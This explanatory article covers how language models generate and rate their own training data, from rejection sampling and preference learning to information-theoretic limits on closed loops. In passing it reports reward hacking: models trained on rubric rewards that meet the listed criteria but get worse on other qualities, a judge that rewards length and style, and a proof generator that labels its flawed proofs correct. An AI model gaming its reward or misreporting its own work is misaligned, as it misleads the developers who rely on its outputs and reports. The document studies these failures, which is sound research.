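# When a model rates its own training data: who supplies the ground truth, and does the data only copy the rater?

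## How does a model generate and rate its own training data?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, most of it by people, and then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions well. When chat assistants were new, this later stage, called post-training, relied largely on people, who wrote sample answers and judged which of two machine-written answers was better. Language models have since taken over much of that work, partly because they cost less. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert puts the cost of one human preference judgement at one to ten dollars or more, and the cost of the same judgement from a model at under a cent.

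Sometimes one model both writes the answers and scores them. For example, DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model from 2026, scores its own answers during training when a task's answers are hard to check, according to the technical notes *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026).

### From one prompt to several answers

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. When they asked it ten times how many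 Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, it answered sometimes two and sometimes three.

Every later step depends on this spread. If a developer switched off the random draw and always took the most probable token, every run would give the same answer, leaving no alternatives to compare by score.

The generator is the model that produces candidate answers, and the rater is the person, program or language model that scores them. A language model in this role is an AI rater, which papers also call a judge, a grader or a verifier. The student is the model that developers then train on the scored answers, usually the generator itself one round later. In self-rating, the same model is both generator and rater. An automatic checker is a program that decides whether an answer is correct, such as a unit test for code, a proof checker for mathematics or a script that matches answers against a key.

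Ground truth is what is actually correct, whatever score a rater gives. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write *u(x, y)* for the true value of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *û(x, y)* for the score a model assigns, for instance when asked for a grade from 1 to 10. Training uses only *û*, although the developer cares about *u*. Even an automatic checker can differ from ground truth, because an answer key that lists one wording will reject a correct answer in another. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) allowed for this in their tests on short factual questions by counting an answer as right if either the key or an audit by a much stronger model accepted it. Human annotators agreed with the audit on 93% of the items.

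### The loop

Each round begins with a set of prompts, often questions left over from an earlier stage of training. The generator samples several answers to each prompt. Yue and Vance draw 32 when measuring how consistent a model's answers are, and Song and colleagues draw 128. The rater scores every answer, and the developer uses the scored answers to train the student, which becomes the generator for the next round. If the model rates its own answers, the student also becomes the next rater, so the rating standard may change along with the answers.

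According to Song and colleagues, a round can help only if the sampled answers differ in quality, the scores at least roughly track that quality, and training faithfully reproduces the improved mix of answers. The generation-verification gap is their term for the improvement that the scores alone make possible, before any training. They measure it separately because a student may do better on a test after a round simply because it has learned the required answer format, while its underlying answers are unchanged.

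Best-of-N sampling uses the ratings without training the model. A developer draws N answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. The training loop instead uses the rater's choices to update the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

### Three uses of a score

An invented example shows what a score can do. A small model receives the question "Which city is the capital of Australia?" and its four sampled answers are Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Sydney again. The correct answer is Canberra. An AI rater scores each answer between 0 and 1. Here is what each training method does with those scores:

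| Sampled answer | Score | Fine-tuning on accepted answers (cut at 0.5) | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning (score minus group average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.4 | Discard | Loses to Canberra, beats Melbourne | −0.05 |
| Canberra | 0.9 | Keep | Beats both others | +0.45 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | Discard | Loses to both others | −0.35 |
| Sydney | 0.4 | Discard | Loses to Canberra, beats Melbourne | −0.05 |

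The simplest method is rejection sampling. The developer keeps only the answers that score above a threshold and fine-tunes the student on them as if a person had written them. In the example, the training data includes the question followed by "Canberra" but leaves out the generator's other answer, "Sydney".

The way a developer selects answers affects which prompts the training data covers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* works through an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt gives five training items, one per prompt. Keeping the five best answers overall also gives five items, but two come from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. A single cut across all prompts therefore tilts the data towards questions on which the generator already scores well. Lambert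 also recommends training a second student on answers picked at random from the same pool, as a control. If the student trained on high-scoring answers does no better, the scores or the available answers carried no useful signal.

Preference pairs make use of the rejected answers as well. Each training item holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, here "Canberra" over "Sydney", "Canberra" over "Melbourne" and "Sydney" over "Melbourne". One common route, which Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, derives in full, is to fit a reward model: a language model with an extra output that returns a single number *r* for any answer. The fit assumes that the probability of preferring answer *i* to answer *j* is

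P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r_i* − *r_j*)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, while an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has a probability of about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model so that the preferred answers in the data get higher scores. Direct preference optimisation instead skips the reward model and raises the student's probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

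The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result. A pair therefore records which answer is better, but not whether either is good. For example, if the question asks for Australia's capital, "Sydney" ranked above "Melbourne" is a valid training pair even though both answers are wrong.

In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, and training makes the student more likely to give high-scoring answers and less likely to give low-scoring ones. Group relative policy optimisation, the variant that Yue and Vance use, compares each score with the average for its prompt. The average in the example is 0.45, so training makes "Canberra" much more probable, "Melbourne" less probable, and "Sydney" slightly less probable.

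Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In the ideal result under this penalty, which Song and colleagues use in their framework, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the four samples reflect the model's real probabilities, so that it answers "Sydney" 50% of the time and "Canberra" and "Melbourne" 25% each. With β at 0.25, "Canberra" rises to about 76%, "Sydney" falls to 21% and "Melbourne" to 3%.

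Because of this multiplication, an answer that starts with a probability near zero stays near zero at any ordinary score, and in practice it never appears among the samples to be rated. Rejection sampling has the same limit, since a filter cannot keep what the generator did not write. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, even a rater with the correct birthday could only have rejected all three dates.

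Developers can reward more than correctness. Yue and Vance give a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". A student that would be right with probability *p* gets an average reward of *p* by answering, so answering gets a higher average reward than "I don't know" only when *p* is above one half. The developers chose these rewards, and the rater judges each answer.

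### Scoring and distillation

In all three methods the generator writes the text and the rater only grades it. In distillation, a teacher, usually a stronger model, writes the answers and the student learns to reproduce them. Lambert notes in the seventh lecture that the word has a technical sense, in which the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, and an everyday sense, in which developers fine-tune a weaker model on a stronger model's text. Both are designed to make the student copy the teacher. For the question about Australia, the teacher would write "Canberra", and the student would learn it even if it had never produced that answer itself.

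The two kinds of training also differ in how much information they give the student. An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, however long the answer. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a student that answers 21 to a maths problem and learns only that 21 is wrong, not whether it took the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic error. The post compares this to playing chess without a coach and hearing only who won. It compares distillation to watching a grandmaster, where every move is instructive but many of the positions are ones a novice will never reach.

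On-policy distillation, the method the post describes, falls in between and can easily be mistaken for scoring. The student model writes its own answer, and a teacher model then grades each token by the probability it assigns to that token. In one example, a small student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooks that they melt. The teacher gives the lowest grades to the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. It barely penalizes the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from the earlier tokens.

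This method copies the teacher, as distillation does, because the penalty reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The dense signal also makes training very efficient. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen3 developers, who used this method to raise a student to 74.4% on a mathematics competition with 1,800 hours of processor time. Reinforcement learning from a similar starting point took 17,920 hours to reach 67.6%.

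Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds distillation in the recipes of many leading models, often with teachers no larger than the student. DeepSeek-V4 is among them, so a single model's training can involve both self-rating and distillation. Cursor, a maker of coding software, even uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher sees a hint in the prompt, and the student is trained to imitate it without seeing the hint. The student still copies the teacher, but the information it gains comes from the hint.

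### The copying objection

Nobody disputes that a distilled student learns what its teacher knew. That is the purpose. The dispute is about raters that only score, and the objection to them takes the form of a dilemma. (To say that a model "knows" an answer means here only that it reliably produces or recognises it.)

A rater model either has the information that Canberra is the capital of Australia or lacks it. If it has the information, its high score for "Canberra" passes it on to the student, which is a slow kind of distillation. If not, its scores bear no relation to the truth, and the student learns nothing about Australia from them. Either way, the student receives only what the rater already had. The conclusion is starker when a model rates its own data, because rater and student start with the same weights, so the student had the rater's information from the beginning. The data processing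 inequality, a theorem of information theory, appears to prove this argument.

A rater's partial knowledge does not obviously answer the objection that the data only copies the rater. If the rater is right seven times in ten, the objector can reply that the student learns its errors along with its correct judgments. Those errors may not be random. Lambert repeats what he calls a colloquial rule of thumb from early debates about AI raters, that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while data from models has little noise and a lot of bias. Random errors tend to cancel over many questions, but a rater that consistently treats Sydney as Australia's capital will reward that answer every time, and the student will become more confident in the wrong answer.

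The dilemma rests on three questionable assumptions. The first is that a model either knows an answer or doesn't, and that producing an answer takes the same knowledge as recognising it. The second is that each question can be considered separately, but the student uses the same weights for every question, so a score on one can change its answers to others. The third is that the rater can use only what it already knows, which is false when the rater is an automatic checker that runs the code.

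If people don't label each answer, where does the rater's standard of correctness come from? Can a student model trained on answers scored this way learn anything that the rater hasn't already learned?

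## Who supplies the standard the rater applies?

The standard usually comes from people or from a program that people wrote, even when nobody looks at the individual answers. People's part is easy to overlook because it often comes several steps before the scoring.

A rater needs a criterion, such as "prefer the true answer", and the knowledge to apply it, such as the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital. A person can write a criterion in one line, and a model can apply it to millions of answers. The knowledge is harder to supply. An AI rater gets most of it from pretraining, the first stage of its training, which uses mostly human-written text.

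Developers divide the work between people and machines in five main ways:

| Arrangement | What people supply | What they leave to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled feedback | A choice between the answers in each training pair | Extending those choices to new answers |
| Written principles | A list of principles | Deciding which answer fits them better |
| Self-rating | Example answers, some rankings, a scoring prompt | Writing and scoring all later answers |
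| Automatic checker | Problems, with answer keys, tests or formal rules | Running the check |
| Rubrics and self-verification | Some criteria and a limited number of expert scores | Applying the criteria, and often writing more of them |

### People compare answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and usually freeze it before they train the student. The reward model then scores the student's new answers, which no person has seen, by extending the pattern in the human choices. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the training signal in RLHF therefore already comes, in a sense, from a model, though one that imitates people.

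Here people supply both the criterion and the knowledge. A labeller who prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" doesn't have to explain why. If the labellers also tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model will learn that preference too, because nothing in the data distinguishes good reasons for a choice from bad ones.

### People write principles and a model applies them

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, replaced individual human choices with a written list of principles. The list, or constitution, includes questions such as whether an answer encourages violence and whether it is truthful. Lambert calls the method the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF.

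In the first stage, the model answers a prompt, draws a principle from the list, criticises its answer against that principle and rewrites it. It repeats this several times with different principles, and the developers then fine-tune it on the final version.

In the rating step, a model receives a prompt, some of the principles and two answers labelled A and B, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. Early versions ended the prompt with "The answer is:", and the developers checked which letter the model assigned the higher probability. They then fitted a reward model to these choices, as they would have done with human ones.

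How much the model must supply itself depends on the principle. A rater can tell whether an answer encourages violence mostly by understanding the text, but to tell whether the answer is truthful, it needs facts about the world, which the principle doesn't contain.

The same paper introduced the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, which now covers any method of this kind, with or without a constitution. In 2023 Lee and colleagues had an off-the-shelf language model label the pairs and compared the outcome with RLHF. Yuan and colleagues report that the two methods did about equally well. Lambert reports, however, that in later studies with broader tests, including reasoning, the best mix had people label the hard items and a model label most of the rest.

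### A model scores its own answers

Constitutional AI still used a separate, fixed reward model, but Yuan and colleagues did not. Their model, built on Meta's Llama 2 70B, wrote answers, scored them and was trained on the results. It had been trained on a good deal of human material before it gave its first score.

That material came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 on 3,200 of these human-written examples. They also wanted examples of good rating, but the collection's rankings have no explanations. So they had the fine-tuned model write assessments with scores, and kept an assessment only if its scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. This gave 1,630 training examples.

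The researchers also chose the scoring prompt, which awards up to five points, adding one at a time as an answer becomes more relevant, complete, useful, clear and expert. With this prompt, and before any training on rating examples, the model agreed with the human ranking on 65.1% of pairs. It agreed on only 26.6% with a different five-point prompt, which described levels of quality as multiple-choice options. Random guessing would give about 50%, so tied scores presumably explain part of the drop.

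The first of the paper's three iterations consisted only of fine-tuning on the human seed data. In each of the other two, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores for each prompt, and trained the model on these pairs by direct preference optimisation. They used 3,964 pairs in the second iteration and 6,942 in the third.

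On 256 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the second model's answer to the first's in 55.5% of cases and the first's in 11.7%, with ties in the rest. The third model beat the second by 47.7% to 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and found the same trend. However, the average answer more than doubled in length over the three iterations, and raters tend to score long answers higher. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little, which the researchers take as a sign that their method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has.

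Most of the model's improvement as a rater came with the human seed data, which included rating examples filtered using the human rankings. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% to 78.7% after training on this data, a gain of 13.6 points. The two self-rated iterations then raised it to 80.4% and 81.7%, adding 3 points in total.

The self-rated iterations also had outside influences. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained with over a million human annotations, wrote the new prompts. Every 200 training steps, Anthropic's Claude 2 compared the latest answers with earlier ones, which helped the researchers decide when to stop and which version to keep.

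### Training the rating as well

In that experiment the model's rating improved only as a by-product of training on answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to train this skill directly. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each answer 11 times. The researchers pick the answer whose scores vary most, and the same model compares the judgements of that answer in pairs, choosing the more accurate one under the same five-point scale. The model then trains on the winning and losing judgements as it does on winning and losing answers.

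The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model. Over four iterations, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding without the extra step reached 35.5%. The researchers also tried a separate reward model with 34 billion parameters as the rater. After one iteration, the win rate was 24.6% with its ratings and 27.9% with the small model's own, so an outside rater isn't necessarily better.

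There is less evidence that the model's ratings improved. Their agreement with human rankings rose, but the gain did not last through the later iterations. On 170 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked, the final model agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time and the starting model 56.0%, a difference of two or three pairs. When comparing judgements, the model also soon developed a bias toward higher scores. It chose the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first iteration and 98% in the second. The average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to distinguish good answers from very good ones. The researchers trained the model's rating in only two of the four iterations.

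*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* presents the method as unsupervised, which is fair for the four iterations, since no person labels anything in them. But the starting model had already learned to follow instructions, and it trained on the Open Assistant rating examples before the first iteration. People also wrote the scale used to make the judgements and to compare them.

### A program checks the answer

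For some tasks, developers don't need an AI rater. *K2-Think* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 prompts with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. In this kind of training, people supply the problems and a way to check the answers, and nobody has to read what the model being trained writes.

Checkers differ in how much people must know in advance. An answer key contains the answer, so someone or something had to solve the problem first. A unit test specifies only what a program should output for a given input, and running the code shows whether the output matches, even if nobody has yet written code that passes.

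A proof checker needs the least human input. The student writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. It can therefore confirm a proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before. Someone still has to translate the theorem into the formal language correctly, because the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

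Checkers reliably test something narrow, which may not be what the developer cares about. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, since a model can reach it through flawed logic or lucky errors. They found that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs as valid. Many proof problems also have no final number to compare with an answer key.

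When a fixed rule fits the task, it can be a much better training signal than a model's judgment. *RLVP* (2026) compares rules with a self-rating critic on norms of good conduct, such as reading a file before overwriting it. The critic missed nearly all violations, even with the rules in its prompt, and larger critics did no better. In another test, the critic caught every violation, yet the model trained on its scores learned nothing, while training with a fixed rule worked in every run. *RLVP* attributes this failure to false alarms, which the critic raised in about 6% of the cases without a violation.

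*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) reports a better result for an AI rater. The student proposed ideas for improving machine-learning systems, and a frozen critic gave all the rewards, with no experiments to check them. The researchers sampled several verdicts on each idea, settling on 16 as a practical number, and gave a reward of +1 if most verdicts predicted an improvement and −1 otherwise. The rewards still helped the student, most clearly on a graph-generation task. This critic was specially trained, whereas the critic in *RLVP* was the student in another role, which may explain part of the difference.

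### Rubrics for tasks without a checker

No program can decide whether an essay is good. *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes that open-ended tasks usually lack a reference answer, and that the qualities people want in a response often conflict. In 2025 and 2026 many developers turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. Each criterion is narrow enough for a yes-or-no verdict. In Lambert's example, a museum curator wants ideas for an exhibition, and the rubric has hard rules, such as exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, and softer principles, such as clear organisation and lively language.

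*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) sets out a common way to turn the verdicts into one reward. Each criterion *j* has a weight *w_j*, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The rater returns *v_j* = 1 if the answer meets the description and 0 if it does not. The reward is

reward = (sum of all *w_j* × *v_j*) / (sum of the positive *w_j*).

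Suppose a prompt asks what Australia's capital is and why it was chosen, and a rubric gives 5 points for naming Canberra, 3 for explaining that it was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, and −2 for adding travel tips. An answer that names Canberra, leaves out the history and recommends a hotel earns (5 − 2) / 8 = 0.375. An answer with both facts and no travel tips earns the maximum of 1.

This rubric contains the fact that the rater needs. A rater that didn't know Australia's capital could still check whether the answer names Canberra. The student can therefore learn something from the rubric's author that the rater doesn't know, a possibility the copying objection leaves out.

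The source of the standard then depends on who writes the rubric. People write some rubrics, but models write many. Lambert shows a template that instructs a model to write 7 to 20 weighted criteria for a science question, from essential facts to common mistakes. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model researches the topic and turns its findings into criteria, and a judge model checks the student's answer against each criterion. The reward is the share of criteria that the answer meets. If the first model consults outside documents, the standard can include facts that neither model had learned. If a model writes the rubric from memory, the knowledge comes from its own training.

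### Experts train a verifier and then step back

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek used rubrics to build a rater for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which no program can check. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. Shao and colleagues then trained a language model, the verifier, to predict the scores. If the expert's score was *s* and the verifier predicted *s′*, the verifier's reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

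The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the flaws. So the experts also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained a second rater, the meta-verifier, on those scores. When they included the meta-verifier's score in the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores were no less accurate. The meta-verifier measured that rise, so an independent check might give a different figure.

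The verifier then supplied the rewards for a generator, a model that wrote proofs. At first the generator tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find errors, so the researchers also rewarded it for assessing its own work accurately. They gave the proof a weight of 0.76 in the reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment a weight of 0.24. The generator could therefore earn some reward by reporting a mistake in its proof, but it earned the most by writing a correct proof and labelling it correct.

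Expert labelling took longer as the proofs got harder, so the researchers replaced it entirely with an automatic procedure in the last two training iterations. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether each reported flaw was real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no reported flaw was confirmed, the proof counted as correct.

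Shao and colleagues report that these labels matched expert judgement well. Outside the training loop, mathematical experts also graded the final system's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the highest human score was 90. The system used a heavy search to reach these results, starting with 64 proofs per problem and analysing each one 64 times. Still, at least on competition problems, the standard that experts had taught the verifier remained good enough to support two iterations of training without new human labels.

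### Human labels and AI labels compared

The usual rule of thumb, that human labels are noisy and AI labels are biased, leaves out how often the two agree. The final model of Yuan and colleagues agreed with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs. The answers were open-ended and often had no single right order, so the disagreements reflect both the model's mistakes and noise in the human rankings. A model at 81.7% would be close to the practical limit if two people agreed on only 85% of such pairs, but would have room to improve if they agreed on 95%.

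At the prices Lambert gives, a human judgement costs at least a hundred times as much as a model's. A developer can spend part of that saving on averaging several scores from the model, but this won't remove a consistent bias. Lambert cites research in which AI raters favour text they wrote, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* describes a growing preference for whichever judgement came first.

People can also supply facts that are too recent for a model to have learned. A doctor who knows that a regulator withdrew a drug last week can bring that fact into the training data through her label, while a model whose training ended last year can't supply it from memory. According to Lambert, leading developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, although he suspects that part of its value may lie in the prompts.

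But the quality of a human label depends on the labeller's understanding. Someone who can't follow a proof can judge only whether it looks convincing, and rewarding that would teach a student to write convincing proofs even if they are wrong. Even the experts who worked with Shao and colleagues became slower as the errors grew subtler. Before automating the labels, the researchers gave the experts the verifier's analyses as a list of possible flaws to review, since confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. The experts still made the final decision.

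### Where the human standard is thinnest

Human influence is hardest to locate when one model does almost everything on a task without a checker. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's own report, describes how DeepSeek dropped the separate reward model for tasks that are hard to check. The model instead scores its own answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its scoring together with its answering. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores and better performance with a minimal but diverse set of human annotations. Apart from those annotations and whatever people contributed to the rubrics, the standard comes from what the model learned earlier, mostly from human text. A developer can give such a rater a firmer standard by also training it on tasks with automatic checkers, hoping that better judgement in mathematics carries over to essays.

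Good criteria, correctly applied, may still leave out part of what people want. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that judges who had the rubric preferred a model trained on rubric rewards to the original model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. This happened even when a stronger verifier supplied the rewards, so mistakes in applying the rubric can't fully explain the disagreement. The judges may be wrong too, but the result suggests that the model learned to meet the listed criteria and became worse on qualities the rubric left out.

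The automatic labeling in *DeepSeekMath-V2* has a different weakness. It marks a proof correct when repeated searches find no genuine flaw. This is reasonable if the verifier can find the kind of error the proof contains, but if it can't, even 64 searches will miss the error and the proof will enter the training data with full marks. Some methods use no verifier and reward whichever answer the model gives most often, so people supply only the questions and the text the model first learned from.

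## Can an AI rater add information to the data?

The copying objection relies on a theorem from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, a person who doesn't know it has one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between two things is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. A witness who always answers correctly supplies the whole bit, one who answers by tossing a coin supplies nothing, and one who is right 80% of the time supplies about 0.28 bits.

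In the formulas below, *X* is the truth about a task, meaning which answers to its questions are correct, and *Z* is the model's weights. The mutual information between them, I(*X*; *Z*), measures how much a person with unlimited time and computing power could work out about the correct answers by studying the weights.

### The limit on a closed loop

Suppose a model *Z* learns from data *D*, and nothing else in its training depends on the truth. The data processing inequality is then

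I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *D*).

A photocopy of a letter can't reveal more about its writer than the letter does, however good the copier. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that *D* and *Z* together carry about *X* can be split in two ways:

I(*X*; *D*, *Z*) = I(*X*; *D*) + I(*X*; *Z* | *D*) = I(*X*; *Z*) + I(*X*; *D* | *Z*).

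The vertical bar means "given", so I(*X*; *Z* | *D*) is the information about *X* that the model adds for a person who already has the data. It is zero because training built the model from the data and random choices unrelated to the truth. Therefore I(*X*; *Z*) = I(*X*; *D*) − I(*X*; *D* | *Z*). The subtracted term can't be negative, so the model holds at most as much information about *X* as the data did.

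Now let the current model, *Z_now*, write the answers and score them, and let a developer train *Z_next* on the result. Every answer and every score comes from *Z_now* plus random draws. The steps form a chain, *X* → *Z_now* → rated data → *Z_next*, and applying the inequality to the chain gives

I(*X*; *Z_next*) ≤ I(*X*; *Z_now*).

In this closed loop, drawing more samples or scoring them more often doesn't raise the limit, because the model's own scores are part of the chain.

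Under this limit, the model can at best lose nothing. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, work out what happens if the developer doesn't filter the data and trains the next model to imitate the current one. With unlimited samples, the ideal next model is an exact copy. With *N* samples per round, in a simplified version of the process, the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ shrinks on average by a fraction 1/*N* each round. With 100 samples, that is 1% per round, and rare answers that don't appear in the sample are lost permanently.

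### What a filter brings in

In a blog post, Blalock argues that the filter matters more than the model that generates the data. The argument uses rejection sampling in its original, statistical sense. A developer wants samples from a target distribution, such as correct and well-written solutions, but can draw only from the model. If the developer keeps each sample with a probability proportional to its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the model, the kept samples follow the target distribution exactly.

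For example, suppose a problem can be solved by two valid methods, the target weights them equally, and the generator uses one nine times as often as the other. To match the target, the developer keeps every solution that uses the rarer method and one in nine of the rest. A filter that checked only correctness would keep all the solutions, and the ratio would stay nine to one.

The method works only if the generator covers the target and the filter can tell which samples belong to it. No filter can keep an answer that the generator doesn't write, and if the generator writes "Canberra" once in a million answers, the developer needs about a million samples for each correct one. Blalock predicts from these conditions that filtering can't make up for a very weak generator, that a better filter will produce a better student, and that the filter will matter less as the generator approaches the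 target. As evidence, Blalock cites work in which a model wrote its own programming puzzles and solved far more of them after training only on solutions that worked.

A filter on generated data can keep the right samples only if it carries information about the target, and the data processing inequality still applies once that information is counted as an input. Blalock therefore goes too far in concluding that the limit on generated data is coverage and filtering rather than the inequality. A reader commenting on Blalock's post notes that in one of the systems it discusses, two of the four models involved worked inside the filter and brought their own knowledge. The reader expects the gains to shrink once the student has absorbed that knowledge.

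Li and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let *S* be a signal that affects which answers the developer keeps or rewards and that doesn't come from the current model alone, such as the results of running code. The next model then depends on both *Z_now* and *S*, so

I(*X*; *Z_next*) ≤ I(*X*; *Z_now*) + I(*X*; *S* | *Z_now*).

The added term measures how much the signal reveals about the truth to someone who already knows everything in the model. If it is above zero, the loop is open. New questions from people can also open a loop, even if nobody labels the answers, because the choice of questions may carry information about the task.

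An AI rater can therefore add information that is new to the student, for instance if the rater was trained on medical journals that weren't in the student's training data. This doesn't answer the copying objection, because the information was already in the rater. The result of running code, by contrast, may be new to everyone.

The formula gives only an upper limit, and a verdict may convey very little of the rater's information. In the birthday experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the model gave three dates, all wrong. A person who considers every day of the year equally likely has about 8.5 bits of uncertainty about the birthday. A rater that had the correct date would remove all 8.5 bits by stating it, but would remove only about 0.01 bits by marking the three dates wrong.

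Li and colleagues still see an advantage in coarse verdicts. If a problem has 1,024 equally acceptable solutions, a reference solution uses 10 bits to single out one of them, and a student that imitates it has to learn a choice that doesn't matter. A right-or-wrong verdict treats all 1,024 alike. This is compatible with Thinking Machines' point that a verdict conveys little information, because some of the extra information in a teacher's text concerns wording rather than correctness.

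### Loops with and without an outside check

Zenil and colleagues compared closed and open loops in a small artificial setting. They chose 48 hidden rules that each generate a sequence of zeros and ones. A program received the first eight digits of a sequence and searched for rules that fitted them. In the closed loop, it picked a rule, used it to predict another digit and treated the prediction as evidence. In the open loops, an outside verifier revealed one true digit per round, either at a random position or at the position where the best candidate rules disagreed most.

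| Loop, after 14 rounds | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Hidden rule recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| Verifier, random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| Verifier, chosen position | 100% | 100% |

The closed loop ended about where it started, close to chance. But in all three loops, the program's chosen rule agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have noticed no difference between them. The closed loop is an extreme case because the program accepted every prediction it made. The experiment shows that recycling predictions this way is useless, but it doesn't test a model that scores its answers and rejects some.

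Li and colleagues describe a failure in unfinished work that used a language model as the judge. The judge had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and decide whether an answer provided it. They trained the judge repeatedly on its own earlier judgements, without any outside list of criteria. The answers stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them after each round, until it rejected nearly all of them. Its criticisms looked plausible at every step, so the decline was hard to detect from inside the training loop. They give no figures, so readers can't tell how fast or how often this happened.

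They present the case as exactly what the closed-loop limit predicts. The limit does predict that the judge could not learn more about what users wanted, but not that the judge would become harsher. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a model trained on its own judgements drifted the other way, towards higher scores. Without an outside reference, nothing corrects a drift in either direction.

An outside signal can also carry information about the wrong thing. Li and colleagues once trained a judge on correct solutions that all came from Google's Gemini models and incorrect ones that all came from Xiaomi's MiMo models. Gemini's solutions tended to be longer and more detailed, so the judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test set stopped improving, yet its written reasoning still looked like careful mathematics. The problem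 disappeared when the researchers mixed the sources so that style no longer predicted correctness.

### A frozen copy as the rater

The criterion has a problem with a very common arrangement, in which a developer freezes a copy of the model before training and uses it as the rater. Li and colleagues count frozen judges as outside signals because the judges don't change along with the student. That is reasonable for a judge with knowledge of its own, but a copy of the student has no information that the student lacks. Anyone with the student's weights could run the copy and work out its verdicts, so I(*X*; *S* | *Z_now*) is exactly zero in the first round.

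In later rounds, the copy can restore information that the student has lost. The loop as a whole still can't surpass the starting model, because every answer and verdict in it comes from that model.

Filtering by such a rater can nevertheless raise accuracy. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and a frozen copy, acting as rater, accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the rater accepts 240 of the 300 right ones and 140 of the 700 wrong ones, so 240 of the 380 accepted answers, or 63%, are right. A student that learns to reproduce this data would be right about twice as often as the original model.

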